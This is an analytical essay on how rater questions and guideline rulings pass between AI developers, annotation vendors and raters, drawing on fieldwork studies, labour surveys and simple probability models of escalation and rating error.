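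The most detailed accounts of this route concern companies that label images. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork at two of them in 2019. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 data workers. The other, in Sofia, had three salaried staff and around 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East. The paper also draws on 24 interviews, some with managers at larger annotation companies and staff at a Berlin firm that uses labelled images.

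In Buenos Aires, annotators took their questions to a reviewer, whom the researchers call Elisabeth. She took the ones she couldn't answer to the team leader, and from there they went to a quality analyst and finally to the client. In Sofia, the founder, Eva, dealt with every client, and a project manager, Ali, answered annotators' questions on Slack. Preference data may raise more questions than image annotation, because it is harder to settle whether an answer is warm enough than where the edge of a scratched car door lies. Language-model projects also have leads, reviewers and managers between the rater and the developer.

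### Deciding whether to ask

Asking a question takes time, and vendors measure annotators' time closely. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes 160 hours of observation at two annotation centres in India, and conversations with 30 annotators, eight team leads and seven managers. Team leads would tell annotators to finish at least 25 tasks an hour if they wanted to leave for lunch. Performance scores included a mark for "goodwill", which depended partly on how compliant an annotator had been.

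An annotator who stops to ask therefore falls behind, and one who asks often may seem difficult to work with. The targets also expose some confusion, because leads treated a low hourly count as a possible sign that an annotator had doubts. But an annotator who guesses quickly keeps her count up, so nobody asks what was unclear.

When raters' pay depends on their work being accepted, as it did for IBM's external raters, they earn nothing for time spent asking a question, but they may also earn nothing if they guess wrong. They have good reason to ask only if they expect an answer before they have to submit their work.

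Some raters don't ask questions because nothing seems unclear to them. On one project in Sofia, annotators sorted photos of faces by sex, age group and seven ethnic categories. No category obviously fit people from the Middle East, where the annotators came from. Yet Ali recalled that nobody had asked him about the project, and he found it easier to manage than others. An intern at the company thought such categories might be too complicated to explain across the language barrier. IBM's external raters also said nothing about tutorials that turned out to be unclear.

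### What leads and managers pass on

*Whose AI Dream?* (2022) draws on interviews with 25 annotators in India, 10 people who ran or managed annotation projects, and 12 practitioners who relied on labelled data. Most of the annotators worked on images or video for self-driving cars. Clients heard only about problems that annotators, checkers and team leads couldn't resolve among themselves.

This spares the client from answering the same easy question 30 times. However, the client then hears mostly about problems that the vendor's staff know they can't solve. A lead who is confidently wrong will answer the question and see no reason to send it on. Elisabeth remembered being entirely sure she understood one client's instructions until the client told the team that her reading was all wrong.

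Sometimes staff know they are guessing what the client wants. The Buenos Aires company once had to count and classify vehicles in petrol station footage, but the client hadn't provided any categories. The team wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," said the quality analyst. The job was a trial for a contract, and other vendors were working on the same task, so it may have been an awkward time to send the client a list of questions.

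Vendors have commercial reasons to avoid troubling a client. At the Indian centres, managers handled clarifications with clients, while senior managers used regular review calls to pitch for more work. The intern in Sofia thought clients would prefer a vendor that "doesn't ask too many questions", although she was talking about the ethics of sensitive labels rather than ordinary ambiguities. But a client can reject work based on a bad guess, and Eva said she would ask the client immediately if her team was unsure about a label. None of these studies counted the questions that managers held back, so there is better evidence that vendors have this incentive than that it keeps questions from reaching clients.

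According to *Whose AI Dream?*, annotators' feedback rarely reached the people above them. Unclear instructions, poor raw data and awkward tools were the main reasons annotators missed their targets. Only one of the 25 annotators described a client acting on his suggestion, by adding a magnifying-glass icon to its labelling tool.

A vendor's checks can also hide a problem from the client. At these companies, three layers of checkers usually brought accuracy to around 98% before delivery. If the checkers fix every mistake caused by a confusing rule, the client receives clean data and never learns that the rule is confusing.

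Messages also change as people summarise them. Suppose the rater with the application letter asks, "Should the warmer answer win if it misses the wrong company name?" Her lead, who has several similar messages, writes that raters are unsure how much warmth matters. In the weekly update, the manager mentions some confusion about tone. The developer replies that the tone should be warm, which is true but makes raters more likely to choose the warmer answer even when it misses the error.

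Answers can also be slow to arrive because, as Tseng and colleagues note, a vendor's staff may work outside the client's business hours. Even a prompt reply may come a day later. At ten minutes per comparison, the pace of OpenAI's WebGPT raters, 40 raters complete 1,920 comparisons in an eight-hour day. If the manager saves the question for a weekly meeting, the raters may complete 9,600 before then. Someone will then have to find the ones that involve the unclear rule.

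### How a ruling changes on the way down

Even a clear ruling from the developer may not reach the raters correctly. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* draws on 19 interviews in 2024 and 2025 with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK. It concerns images and other sensor data for vehicles, and none of the interviewees worked as an annotator.

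An expert at an annotation company said the company often revised clients' guidelines because annotators shouldn't have to read 140 pages to understand them. The shorter versions may well have been better, but an editor who doesn't know why a rule exists can't tell whether it is safe to cut. If the client never sees the revision, its staff will interpret the data using rules the annotators haven't read.

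Another interviewee, a university researcher and not a vendor employee, said that carmakers' instructions were "incomplete or altered" by the time they reached annotators. A quality expert at the annotation company considered the missing feedback loop the most striking gap, because teams couldn't adjust during the work and repeated their mistakes. A machine-learning expert at a carmaker said that in-house teams can lose details too, because they may explain them in meetings without writing them down, and people then forget them.

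Vendors differ widely in how they handle instructions. Greene (2021), in *Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation*, graded practices that he and his colleagues at Adobe had encountered at vendors. The worst included changing instructions unilaterally and giving annotators no way to ask questions. One of the best was to let annotators ask questions in the labelling software, where the client could reply, and to pay them for the time this took. Some vendors also recorded which version of the instructions each label followed, which lets a client check whether a correction has reached the annotators.

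A vendor can correct its workers faster than a distant developer could. In the Indian companies, checkers sent mistakes back for annotators to fix first thing the next day. In Sofia, Ali called annotators into the office when their work was visibly inconsistent. Fast correction helps as long as the person giving it understands the rule.

### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

For language-model work, most of the public evidence comes from journalists, a union and the raters themselves. In 2025, GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). Their work included grading and rewriting AI responses.

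AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 US data workers at GlobalLogic and other vendors, with 15 follow-up interviews, conducted between April and July 2025. AWU-CWA is the union trying to organise GlobalLogic's raters, and it recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, so the percentages may not hold for raters in general. Only 14% said the standards for remaining in good standing were completely clear, and 46% said that at least several times a week they received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. One GlobalLogic worker had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover the range of AI responses raters saw.

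Raters could escalate or skip difficult tasks, and more than 60% did so at least occasionally because the time limit was too short. But escalating or skipping a task doesn't necessarily show which rule was unclear. In late 2024, Google also narrowed this option for specialised Gemini answers. It began encouraging raters who lacked the necessary expertise to rate the parts they understood, rather than pass the answer to someone with that expertise.

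Raters also lost ways to consult one another. In January 2025, union members used GlobalLogic's social channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions, and two weeks later the company banned the channels during working hours. By May, Fraizer reports, content moderators could no longer ask each other too many questions, although they still had to be 97% accurate. GlobalLogic had also fired Ricardo Levario, one of the organisers, soon after he filed a complaint with Hitachi. Fortune (2025) describes him as a task lead on a team of raters, so raters may have taken their questions to him.

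These disputes were about pay and organising, and none of the accounts describes GlobalLogic punishing raters for questioning a guideline or forbidding them to ask their supervisors about one. But a rater who has seen colleagues lose their jobs after complaining may not want to risk questioning a guideline. One contractor with post-traumatic stress disorder told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they could lose their job for complaining about distressing content.

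GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google said that Hitachi employed the raters and was responsible for their employment conditions. Google's statement doesn't establish who settles questions about how to rate its products.

### Scale AI's Outlier

Outlier, a platform powered by Scale AI, advertises that it connects experts "directly" with leading AI research teams. It has more than 900,000 experts and says they train AI for OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Some raters describe much less contact. *Not a scam, but still not great*, an anonymous Glassdoor review, complains that nobody would answer questions about unclear instructions and that raters couldn't ask the people reviewing their work to clarify feedback. *Horrible Onboarding* (2025), another Glassdoor review, says that the people grading raters didn't seem to understand the guidelines and that support sent only automated replies.

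The Glassdoor review *Dishonest, disorganized, and exploitive organization* says that people at Outlier's webinars kept asking the same questions, which the reviewer considered stupid. A gap in the guidelines could also explain the repetition. The reviewer added that project instructions were poorly written and rarely updated, except for those from one team the reviewer considered outstanding.

Anonymous complaints are weak evidence, because people who have lost work have more reason to write them. Two short Glassdoor reviews from April 2026 are more favourable about flexibility and pay. But a former Outlier worker gave AWU-CWA and TechEquity an account similar to the complaints. Someone who lacked the worker's business expertise had marked down one of the worker's responses. The worker could appeal, but managers often told people to raise their average by doing more good work instead.

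AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a rater in India who had compared pairs of model answers and who said they got no proper response after Outlier suspended their account. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch's accusations of wage theft but didn't answer its specific questions.

Scale AI has announced some improvements. *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* promises priority support for top contributors, and *Our Commitment to Contributors* describes a central hub that keeps raters informed about changes. But raters misled by a bad rule are more likely to have poor records, so they are less likely to qualify for priority support.

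On at least some Outlier projects, raters could ask questions and appeal grades, but there is little evidence that their questions changed the guidelines.

### Raters and developers who don't know each other

Ali managed a project in which annotators outlined damage on photographs of cars, but he didn't know what the outlines were for. Eva believed they would help insurers process claims through an app but wasn't certain. Katya, the rater who joined Mercor, knew the developer only as "the client". Raters in this position can't look up what the developer has published, and they have to guess which details matter. With the application letter, for example, it would help to know whether the developer wants the model to encourage nervous applicants or to proofread. One expert in the vehicle study had heard annotators say they could do better if they knew what the data would train.

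Developers may know just as little about raters. Greene encountered vendors that delivered only merged labels, with no record of which rater had chosen what. A developer with such data can't see that one rater always picks the warmer answer, let alone ask why. A rater ID number on each label would be enough to let the vendor forward the question without revealing a name. But the rater may have left by then. The data workers in the 2025 survey had been with their current employer for a median of one year, and one Outlier reviewer said projects no longer lasted more than a couple of weeks.

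Some developers do meet raters. At a 2024 event, OpenAI introduced three expert trainers who had worked on several projects over a year, and the audience could ask them questions. Outlier has tested a feature that lets customers search for, screen and invite individual contributors. In both cases the developer picks the raters, so neither is evidence that an ordinary rater can get a question answered.

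On open marketplaces, workers could write to requesters without either side knowing much about the other. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, interviewed 52 requesters, 46 of whom had used Mechanical Turk. Most had only a vague idea of who did their tasks. One communicated regularly with a few workers, but realised that the people who wrote were not typical. In Huynh and colleagues' survey, most of the requesters whom workers had rated on communication had good ratings for it.

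On these marketplaces, requesters who received poor data tended to blame "bad actors", and Huynh and colleagues found incomplete instructions in 12 of the 56 tasks they could inspect. But a worker who noticed a gap in the instructions could usually message the requester without first persuading a lead and a manager.

Developers have good reasons for confidentiality. Tseng and colleagues point out that companies often choose vendors because the data must stay private. Under a non-disclosure agreement, a vendor's staff can use internal tools and data that the company couldn't show to an open crowd. The prompts on Project Lily, for instance, came from real ChatGPT users. Labels can also reveal a company's plans, and the client in the car project didn't want Miceli and colleagues to publish the details of its labels. Confidentiality also benefits data quality, because raters who don't know whose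 model they are judging can't favour it. Withholding raters' names from the developer also protects the raters' privacy.

These are reasons to withhold names, and sometimes the purpose of the work, but a manager could still forward the question about the application letter without identifying the rater or the developer.

### How one person can block forty raters

Suppose 40 raters encounter the same gap in the guidelines, and each has a 30% chance of asking about it. Each question goes first to a lead and then to a manager, and each of them has a 50% chance of forwarding it. These numbers are illustrative, since none of the studies above measured them.

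If the lead and the manager decide about every message separately, the chance that a given rater asks and the question reaches the developer is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075. The chance that at least one question arrives is

1 − (1 − 0.075)^40 ≈ 0.96

On average, raters ask 12 questions and three reach the developer, which is enough to reveal the problem.

But a manager who considers a topic too trivial to raise with the client will probably think the same when it comes up again. Suppose the manager decides only once, and that decision applies to every question about the topic. At least one question almost certainly gets past the lead, but the developer hears of it only if the manager's single decision is favourable:

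0.5 × (1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.5)^40) ≈ 0.50

The answer would still be 50% with 400 raters. The table shows how the developer's chance of hearing about the gap depends on raters' willingness to ask.

| Chance that each rater asks | Lead and manager decide per message | Manager decides once per topic | Lead and manager each decide once per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 64% | 44% | 25% |
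| 2% | 18% | 17% | 14% |

How the manager decides makes little difference when raters are afraid or too busy to ask, because few questions reach the manager. If raters ask freely, the manager's decision matters most, and adding leads does little to change that. With five leads who each handle eight raters and decide once per topic, the developer still hears of the gap only 48% of the time if the manager also decides once.

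Real managers probably fall between the two cases, since they may eventually raise a question that keeps coming up. But a vendor where one person handles all contact with the client, as Eva did in Sofia, risks being closer to the second case.

The difference also affects what a developer can conclude from hearing nothing. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance of such a gap in the guidelines at 50%, and nobody reports gaps that don't exist. Silence lowers that chance to 4% if the lead and the manager decide per message, but only to 33% if the manager decides once per topic.

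## Working with large vendor pools

If a developer spoke to every rater, no single manager could keep a problem from reaching the developer, but the time required grows with the number of raters. At 15 minutes per rater each week, 20 raters take five hours and 2,000 take 500 hours, the working week of about 12 people. Speaking to all 30,000 people in Mercor's workforce would take nearly 190 full-time staff. A developer that needs thousands of raters has to choose which messages are worth a conversation.

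### What to write once and what to discuss

Most of what raters need to hear applies to all of them, so the developer can publish it once. For example, the developer might decide that an answer that catches the wrong company name in the application letter beats a warmer one that misses it, and publish that ruling with the example. It can also publish the project's purpose and any changes to the guidelines this way.

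Even feedback on individual mistakes can be reused. If a developer tests raters on 100 pairs and spends ten minutes writing an explanation of each correct choice, the work will take about 17 hours. Software can then show each rater the explanations for the pairs they got wrong, however many raters there are. Workers in the nutrition experiment learned from a dietitian's written explanations without anyone talking to them.

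A conversation is worth the time when nobody could have written the message in advance. A rater may have misread a rule in a way that no stored explanation covers, or a lawyer may dispute a correction and be right. The developer may also want to hear about problems that raters wouldn't think to report.

Raters' questions take much less time to read than to answer. Suppose 2,000 raters send 400 questions in a week, and the questions concern 30 different gaps in the guidelines. At 15 minutes each, personal replies would take 100 hours, while one ruling per gap would take seven and a half. Reading all 400 questions at half a minute each would take a little over three hours. These numbers are invented, but a larger pool will mostly find the same gaps, so the time spent on rulings grows much more slowly than the pool. The developer also has time to read every question, which removes the main reason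 for letting a vendor filter them.

Listening to raters in person doesn't have to take more time in a larger pool. Talking with a random sample of 20 raters for 15 minutes each takes five hours a week. If a tenth of raters share a misreading, the sample will include at least one of them about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20), whether the pool has 2,000 people or 20,000. If only 2% share it, the chance is 33% in one week but rises to 80% over four weeks with a new sample each week.

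### Three projects that used outside raters

Meta's *MENLO* collected preference pairs in 47 language varieties, using a small group of experts alongside the vendor's raters. The researchers first rated responses themselves in five languages they spoke, and struggled to agree. They then rewrote the prompts and guidelines, dividing broad ideas such as tone into components that a rater could look for separately. Next, they held live sessions to train one or two experts for most of the languages, while the vendor prepared its own raters with a video, clarification documents and quizzes. Both groups took practice tests that the researchers had already rated, with a pass mark of 80%.

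During the main job, both groups could use an escalation log, a shared record of difficult cases and questions about the guidelines. The experts had more live question sessions than the vendor's raters and filled in a survey after each task. They also supplied reference labels for some of the responses, and the researchers compared these labels with the vendor's ratings to find systematic errors.

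Agreement among raters was 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. This makes agreement look stronger than it was, since about a fifth of the pairs of ratings for the same item differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. With that much disagreement, the common version of alpha, which squares the differences, would be at most about 0.72. The 0.84 may come from another version of alpha or a cleaner set of ratings. Alpha can also be high without many exact matches. A small AI judge reached 0.81 against the human ratings but gave exactly the same grade only 35% of the time.

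Raters who agree almost perfectly can still share a misreading. *MENLO* gives the example of a Danish prompt asking how to read tiny writing on one's wrist during an exam. The response that refuses to help with cheating and offers study tips has a grade of 2 out of 5, while the one that suggests where to put the writing has a 4. The pair seems to belong to the part of the dataset on fair tone, where the guidelines ask for language that isn't preachy. The grades may be right as judgements of tone alone. But a developer that used them as general preferences would be training its model to help people cheat, and no agreement statistic would reveal this.

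*SAM 3*, Meta's image project, relied more heavily on the vendor. The researchers communicated with the vendor's staff through weekly meetings, a question sheet, frequent guideline updates and a chat thread, and the staff then dealt with the annotators. The vendor trained annotators for two days on each task, and annotators could start the main job only after the vendor's checkers or the researchers had approved their practice work. The checkers then reviewed about 10% of annotations, ranging from 5% to 20% depending on how complex the task was. The researchers also examined small samples and checked the vendor's checkers.

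Annotators worked full-time for an hourly wage and were told to reject a job if they were still unsure after looking something up. They therefore had less reason to guess than people paid only for accepted work. A vendor can evidently pass questions and rulings between annotators and researchers, but this project's questions were easier to settle than many about preferences. A researcher can decide once whether the outline of a person includes their backpack, but a ruling on how warm one letter should be may not help with the next.

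The third project, described in *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025), collected preference data in Polish. About 40% of its raters came from the research institutes involved, and the rest worked under contract through the company KODA.AI. All raters first judged 100 samples that experts had already labelled. They received individual reports, discussed difficult cases in groups, and could continue only if they agreed with the experts often enough. Senior raters then checked part of every batch. When raters judged similar prompts differently, the senior raters were supposed to look for a misunderstanding and flag any gap in the guidelines.

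That last instruction matters because disagreement may come from flawed guidelines as well as from rater error. Another rule could have worked against it. Raters could skip up to 40% of ranking tasks but only 5% of rating tasks, so someone who found many rating tasks unclear would eventually have to guess. A single ranking mistake could also affect several preference pairs, since each ranking of four responses produced up to six.

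None of the three projects randomly assigned raters to direct or relayed contact. In the Polish project, the two groups also did different work, because Kocoń and colleagues gave all the sensitive prompts to trained staff at one institute. The projects show that these arrangements can work with a vendor, but not how much any part of them improved the data.

### Experts, answer logs and written rules

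An expert intermediary can do more than a manager who only forwards messages. On the project behind the *Aya Dataset* (2024), a multilingual collection of instructions and answers, regional leads met "language ambassadors" every week to answer their questions and hear their ideas. The ambassadors also held sessions where they worked alongside the annotators in their language. Someone who does the task will run into some of its problems without waiting for a rater to report them. IBM used its internal raters in much the same way. But an ambassador who is the only contact for a language can stop a question from being passed on, just as a vendor's manager can.

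An answer log reduces that dependence, because everyone can look up a ruling after one person has asked for it. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety test in African languages, had 14 annotators working in seven languages. Each language had a private Slack channel where annotators could question the researchers, and a document that recorded common questions and their answers, including one about the names of foreigners who were not well known in the region. Annotators had the log as well as direct contact, so the project doesn't show that a log would be enough by itself. Raters also consult a log only when they know they have a question, so it won't help those who have confidently misread a rule.

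Written requirements can deal with some questions before anyone asks them. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose two documents for a developer and a vendor. One records what they have agreed about the purpose of the data, quality checks, feedback and ownership of the guidelines. The other sets out individual rules, each with a situation, a required action, a reason and a test. For the application letter, a rule might look like this:

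"When a user asks whether a text is ready to send, and only one output points out a serious mistake in it, the rater must prefer that output, even if it is less warm, because the user is about to send the text. The test of this rule is whether raters agree with the developer's staff on at least nine of ten such pairs."

Stating the reason helps a vendor that shortens the guidelines to keep the part that matters.

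Peng and colleagues checked their proposal on paper against 44 causes of annotation errors in data for vehicles. By their count, the agreement addresses 29 of the causes and the individual rules address 18, with some overlap. They haven't tested whether annotators who use these documents make fewer errors. Their example also gives conflicting instructions for unblurred faces, which annotators are to blur according to one passage and flag according to another, so annotators would still need somebody to ask.

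Such flaws seem to be common. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting large language models, cites an analysis of human-evaluation guidelines from major language-technology conferences and journals. The analysis found that 77% had at least one of eight recurring weaknesses, such as ambiguous definitions and missing edge cases. The eight also included ethical oversights, so the share with unclear instructions may be lower. *Thomson* recommends screening draft guidelines before experts spend time on them, then having the experts try them on a varied batch with many edge cases. If two experts can't agree, a neutral expert decides, so that the more persistent one doesn't win by default.

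Automated hints are the cheapest substitute, but they only detect faults that someone has anticipated. In the study by Rosenthal and colleagues, external raters also valued them much less than internal raters did.

### Whether AI judges expose or conceal unclear guidelines

AI judges are language models that assess outputs in place of people. When several of them apply the same guidelines independently, examining their disagreements can reveal where the guidelines are unclear. Showing raters a judge's answer before they have formed their own can hide this lack of clarity.

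The best evidence for the first effect comes from Nakamura, Tan and Yean's *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026). They drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. Thirteen language models, the three researchers and a group of 165 crowd workers classified texts using the same written rules. The researchers didn't discuss difficult cases with one another, because the models couldn't have benefited from the discussion.

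Every model except an older one agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The crowd workers agreed with the researchers much less often. Models disagreed with one another more on the texts that people disagreed about. When the researchers clarified a vague set of rules, agreement rose among people and between people and models. This suggests that models and people had trouble with the same gaps in the rules, so a developer could look for such gaps by running several models before any rater starts work. An experiment by He and colleagues used the same approach with tutoring transcripts.

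These findings warrant caution because the tasks were yes-or-no classifications and only three people set the human standard. A language model also helped write the rules, which could have made them easier for other models to follow. However, the main findings held for three studies with their original rules.

The results suggest that a developer may not need thousands of raters to apply rules that models can apply equally well. A small group that writes and tests the guidelines could be enough, and the developer could talk to everyone in it. A small group isn't enough when the developer wants raters' own knowledge or opinions, because a model following the developer's rules can't supply those.

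Models can also suggest changes to guidelines. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes giving a model the guidelines and evidence of disagreements between model labels and reference labels, then asking it to propose revisions. This requires somebody to have already decided the right answers.

For preference data, an AI judge may be less sensitive to the guidelines. *MENLO* tested eight models with and without the detailed criteria for each grade. On average, the criteria raised agreement with people's preferences by 2.5 percentage points when a model graded one response at a time, but by only about one point when it saw both responses together. If a judge makes nearly the same choices without the criteria, those choices are weak evidence of whether the criteria are clear. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow criteria more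 closely.

AI judges can also overstate improvements. In the same project, the researchers trained a language model using one AI judge's scores, then had people and a second trained judge compare it with the original in ten languages. People scored the new model 0.36 points higher on the five-point scale, while the second judge scored it 0.86 points higher. The researchers suspect that judges give higher scores to text that exaggerates how native speakers write.

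For *SAM 3*, Meta trained AI judges on people's earlier decisions to accept or reject outlines. These judges roughly doubled the speed of annotation and left people more time for difficult cases. But a judge trained on past ratings will also learn any mistake that people made consistently, and will then approve more examples of it.

AI is most likely to conceal raters' confusion when they see a model's answer too early. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset about speakers' attributes, showed annotators model suggestions only after they had made their own choices, to avoid influencing them. The suggestions were still a useful check. For example, one model identified that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggested a vegetarian speaker, which annotators had missed. If the suggestions had come first, annotators who were unsure about a rule might have accepted them, and their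 agreement would have made it look as if they understood the rule.

A chatbot that answers raters' questions could have the same effect. If a rater asks whether warmth outweighs a missed mistake, the chatbot may give a plausible answer that the developer has never considered. The rater then carries on, and the developer never learns that the guidelines don't cover the question. A safer chatbot would quote only rulings from the answer log and send every other question to the developer.

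### Terms for a vendor contract

A developer can write much of this into its contract with the vendor. The terms below are suggestions based on the projects and experiments above, and no study has tested them together.

| Term | Possible wording | What the developer can monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Route for questions | Raters can ask from inside the task, on paid time, and the developer sees every question in their own words | Number of questions from each team |
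| Response time | The developer rules within one working day, and raters set affected pairs aside until then without losing pay | Time from a question to its ruling, and from the ruling to its first use |
| Versioned guidelines | Every judgement records the version the rater used, and the developer approves the vendor's summaries and training notes | Choices on pairs where a new version reverses the answer |
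| Access to raters | Each week the developer selects 20 raters at random for paid 15-minute calls without their managers | Problems that come up in calls but not in the log |

The route for questions will work only if using it doesn't hurt the vendor. In the example from Peng and colleagues, the client can reject a whole batch if annotators miss too many road users. A vendor under that pressure may prefer to correct confusing cases without telling the client. The contract could therefore require the developer to pay for any work raters must redo when a question reveals a guideline error.

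Meeting the response time is mostly the developer's responsibility, and it matters more as the pool grows. At the pace of OpenAI's WebGPT raters, 2,000 people complete 96,000 comparisons in an eight-hour day. If one in a hundred involves an unclear rule, a day's delay affects 960 comparisons, and a delay of five working days affects 4,800. Weekly calls, as in Peng and colleagues' example, would be too slow. Having every rater wait for a reply, as some workers did in the WingIt experiment, would be too expensive. Setting the affected pairs aside lets raters continue with the other 99%.

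Version numbers make it possible to find the judgements that a bad rule affected. Peng and colleagues also suggest retraining every active annotator after a major revision. An hour of retraining for 2,000 raters takes 2,000 paid hours, so it makes sense to reserve this for changes that invalidate earlier judgements. For a clarification, a short notice with an example may be enough, as long as raters' answers on a few test pairs show that they have understood it.

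Vendors are most likely to resist giving the developer access to raters, since a client that knows the raters could hire them directly. A promise not to recruit them would address that, and the calls can be held on the vendor's platform without revealing anyone's name. The developer should choose the raters itself, because a vendor would probably offer its best people. It should include some raters whom the vendor recently removed for low agreement, because they may have been following a bad rule more faithfully than everyone else rather than being careless.

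Finally, the developer can test the route by including a few pairs that the guidelines deliberately leave open, much as Manam and Quinn planted ambiguities in their search tasks. If hundreds of raters judge such a pair and no question reaches the log, either they didn't notice the gap or something kept them from reporting it. The developer can ask about that pair in the next week's calls.

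## Telling guideline errors from rater errors

When raters keep disagreeing with a developer's staff, the developer can try to correct the raters or the guidelines. Replacing raters doesn't help if they are following a bad rule, and rewriting a clear rule does little if they are tired. The two causes produce different patterns in the data, but the level of agreement among raters, which many projects rely on, can be the same in both cases.

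### What extra raters can correct

Take 1,000 comparisons between two outputs, and assume that the developer's staff always know which output is right. Each rater picks the wrong one 20% of the time, independently of the other raters and equally often on every comparison. If three raters judge each pair and the majority decides, the result is wrong only when at least two of them slip:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

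A majority of three is therefore wrong on 10.4% of comparisons, and a majority of five on 5.8%.

Now suppose the guidelines ask for warmth and don't mention mistakes. In 100 of the 1,000 comparisons, the warmer output misses a serious mistake, such as the wrong company name in the application letter. Raters who follow the guidelines pick the warmer output unless they choose the other by accident, so they are wrong in 80% of these 100 comparisons.

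| Raters per comparison | Error with sound guidelines | Error on the 100 affected comparisons | Total error with the guideline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 26% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 89.6% | 18.3% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 94.2% | 14.6% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 98.0% | 11.6% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 10.3% |

Adding raters moves the total error towards 10%, not zero. It makes the result worse on the affected comparisons, because the majority becomes more likely to repeat the misreading. Pradhan and colleagues warn that combining answers can amplify a bias that workers share.

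Unanimity is misleading too. If five raters pick the same output, a developer that assumes all errors are random will calculate a 99.9% chance that they are right. With the guideline error, the chance is 90%, even if 50 raters agree.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove a similar result for repeated checks of a single label. If a shared bias is strong enough, a method that treats the checks as independent ends up assigning near-certainty to a wrong label. A method that allows for the bias avoids this false certainty, but more checks of the same kind may never show which label is right. The developer then needs a kind of evidence that the bias affects differently. Yang and colleagues' method for choosing that evidence requires knowing how strongly each bias affects each kind of check, which a developer that hasn't yet noticed a misreading won't know.

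### Comparing two kinds of agreement

Two raters agree when both follow the guidelines or both misapply them, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of comparisons. The guideline error doesn't change this rate, but it lowers agreement between the developer and a rater from 80% to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

That fall could have other causes, but most of them affect at least one other figure:

| Situation | Developer and rater | Two raters | Two members of staff |
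|---|---|---|---|
| Raters slip on 20% | 80% | 68% | 100% |
| Raters slip on 20%, and guidelines are wrong on a tenth of items | 74% | 68% | 100% |
| Raters slip on 20%, and guidelines leave a tenth of items open, so raters guess | 77% | 66% | 100% |
| Raters slip on 26% | 74% | 62% | 100% |
| Raters slip on 20%, and staff slip on 10% | 74% | 68% | 82% |

If raters had become less careful, they would also agree less with one another. Careless staff are harder to tell apart from bad guidelines, because both produce 74% and 68%. The two cases differ only in the last column, so two members of staff should judge the same comparisons independently before anyone blames the guidelines.

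The example assumes that slips are independent and equally likely on every comparison, that the guidelines clearly point to the wrong output on the affected comparisons, and that the developer's judgement is the right standard. The last assumption fails when raters are there to give their own opinions. In practice, differences in difficulty between comparisons matter most. If raters slip on 5% of easy comparisons and 35% of hard ones, and there are equally many of each, they still match the developer 80% of the time but agree with one another 72.5% of the time. Surprisingly high agreement among raters is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that they share a misreading.

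OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project allows a rough check against real data. Raters agreed with one another 72% of the time and with researchers about as often, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If raters and researchers had all made independent errors in applying the same standard, a majority of three raters should have matched a researcher on about 79% of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues report 77%. The figures come from different sets of comparisons, but they make it unlikely that raters shared a large misreading that researchers didn't.

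### How many reference labels it takes

To detect a fall from 80% to 74%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of success, the developer needs about 370 reference labels on randomly chosen comparisons:

n = ((1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.74 × 0.26)) / 0.06)² ≈ 370

That would take about 62 hours of staff time at ten minutes each, the pace of OpenAI's WebGPT raters. The calculation also assumes that the developer already knows agreement should be 80%. If the developer has to estimate that figure from an earlier batch, it needs about 770 labels from each batch.

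Many projects check far fewer items. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculate that checking 100 items from a batch of 1,000 with a true error rate of 10% gives a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points. Such a check could easily miss a guideline error that lowers agreement by six points.

Klie and colleagues recommend deciding whether a batch is good enough instead of estimating its exact error rate. Staff can then label one item at a time and stop once the answer is clear. In their calculations, this roughly halves the number of labels needed. For the example here, the average would be about 230 labels if the guidelines contain the error and 150 if they don't. The reduction is smaller when the true error rate lies between the two rates the test is meant to distinguish.

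A question from a rater can save much more, around 60 hours of labelling, if it reaches the developer. If a rater writes that the guidelines don't cover warm outputs that miss a mistake, the developer can pick out those comparisons, where raters match its staff only 20% of the time. Six reference labels are then enough. At most two of the six will match in 90% of cases if the rater is right, but in only 1.7% of cases if agreement is really 80%. Even if half the comparisons are unaffected, about 20 labels are enough.

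### How a vendor's checks can enforce a misreading

In OpenAI's 2019 project, Scale AI ran the quality checks. According to Ziegler and colleagues, Scale had a few trusted raters judge a large number of comparisons, and used the ones that several raters agreed on as benchmark items. It mixed these unmarked into the freelancers' ordinary work, and varied how often they appeared according to its confidence in each freelancer. It then removed freelancers who did badly on them.

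This is a sensible way to catch random errors. If three trusted raters each misjudge 20% of comparisons at random, and Scale keeps only the comparisons where all three agree, about 1.5% of the benchmark answers will be wrong. But if the trusted raters have also learned the bad rule about warmth, about 11% will be wrong, nearly all of them because of the rule.

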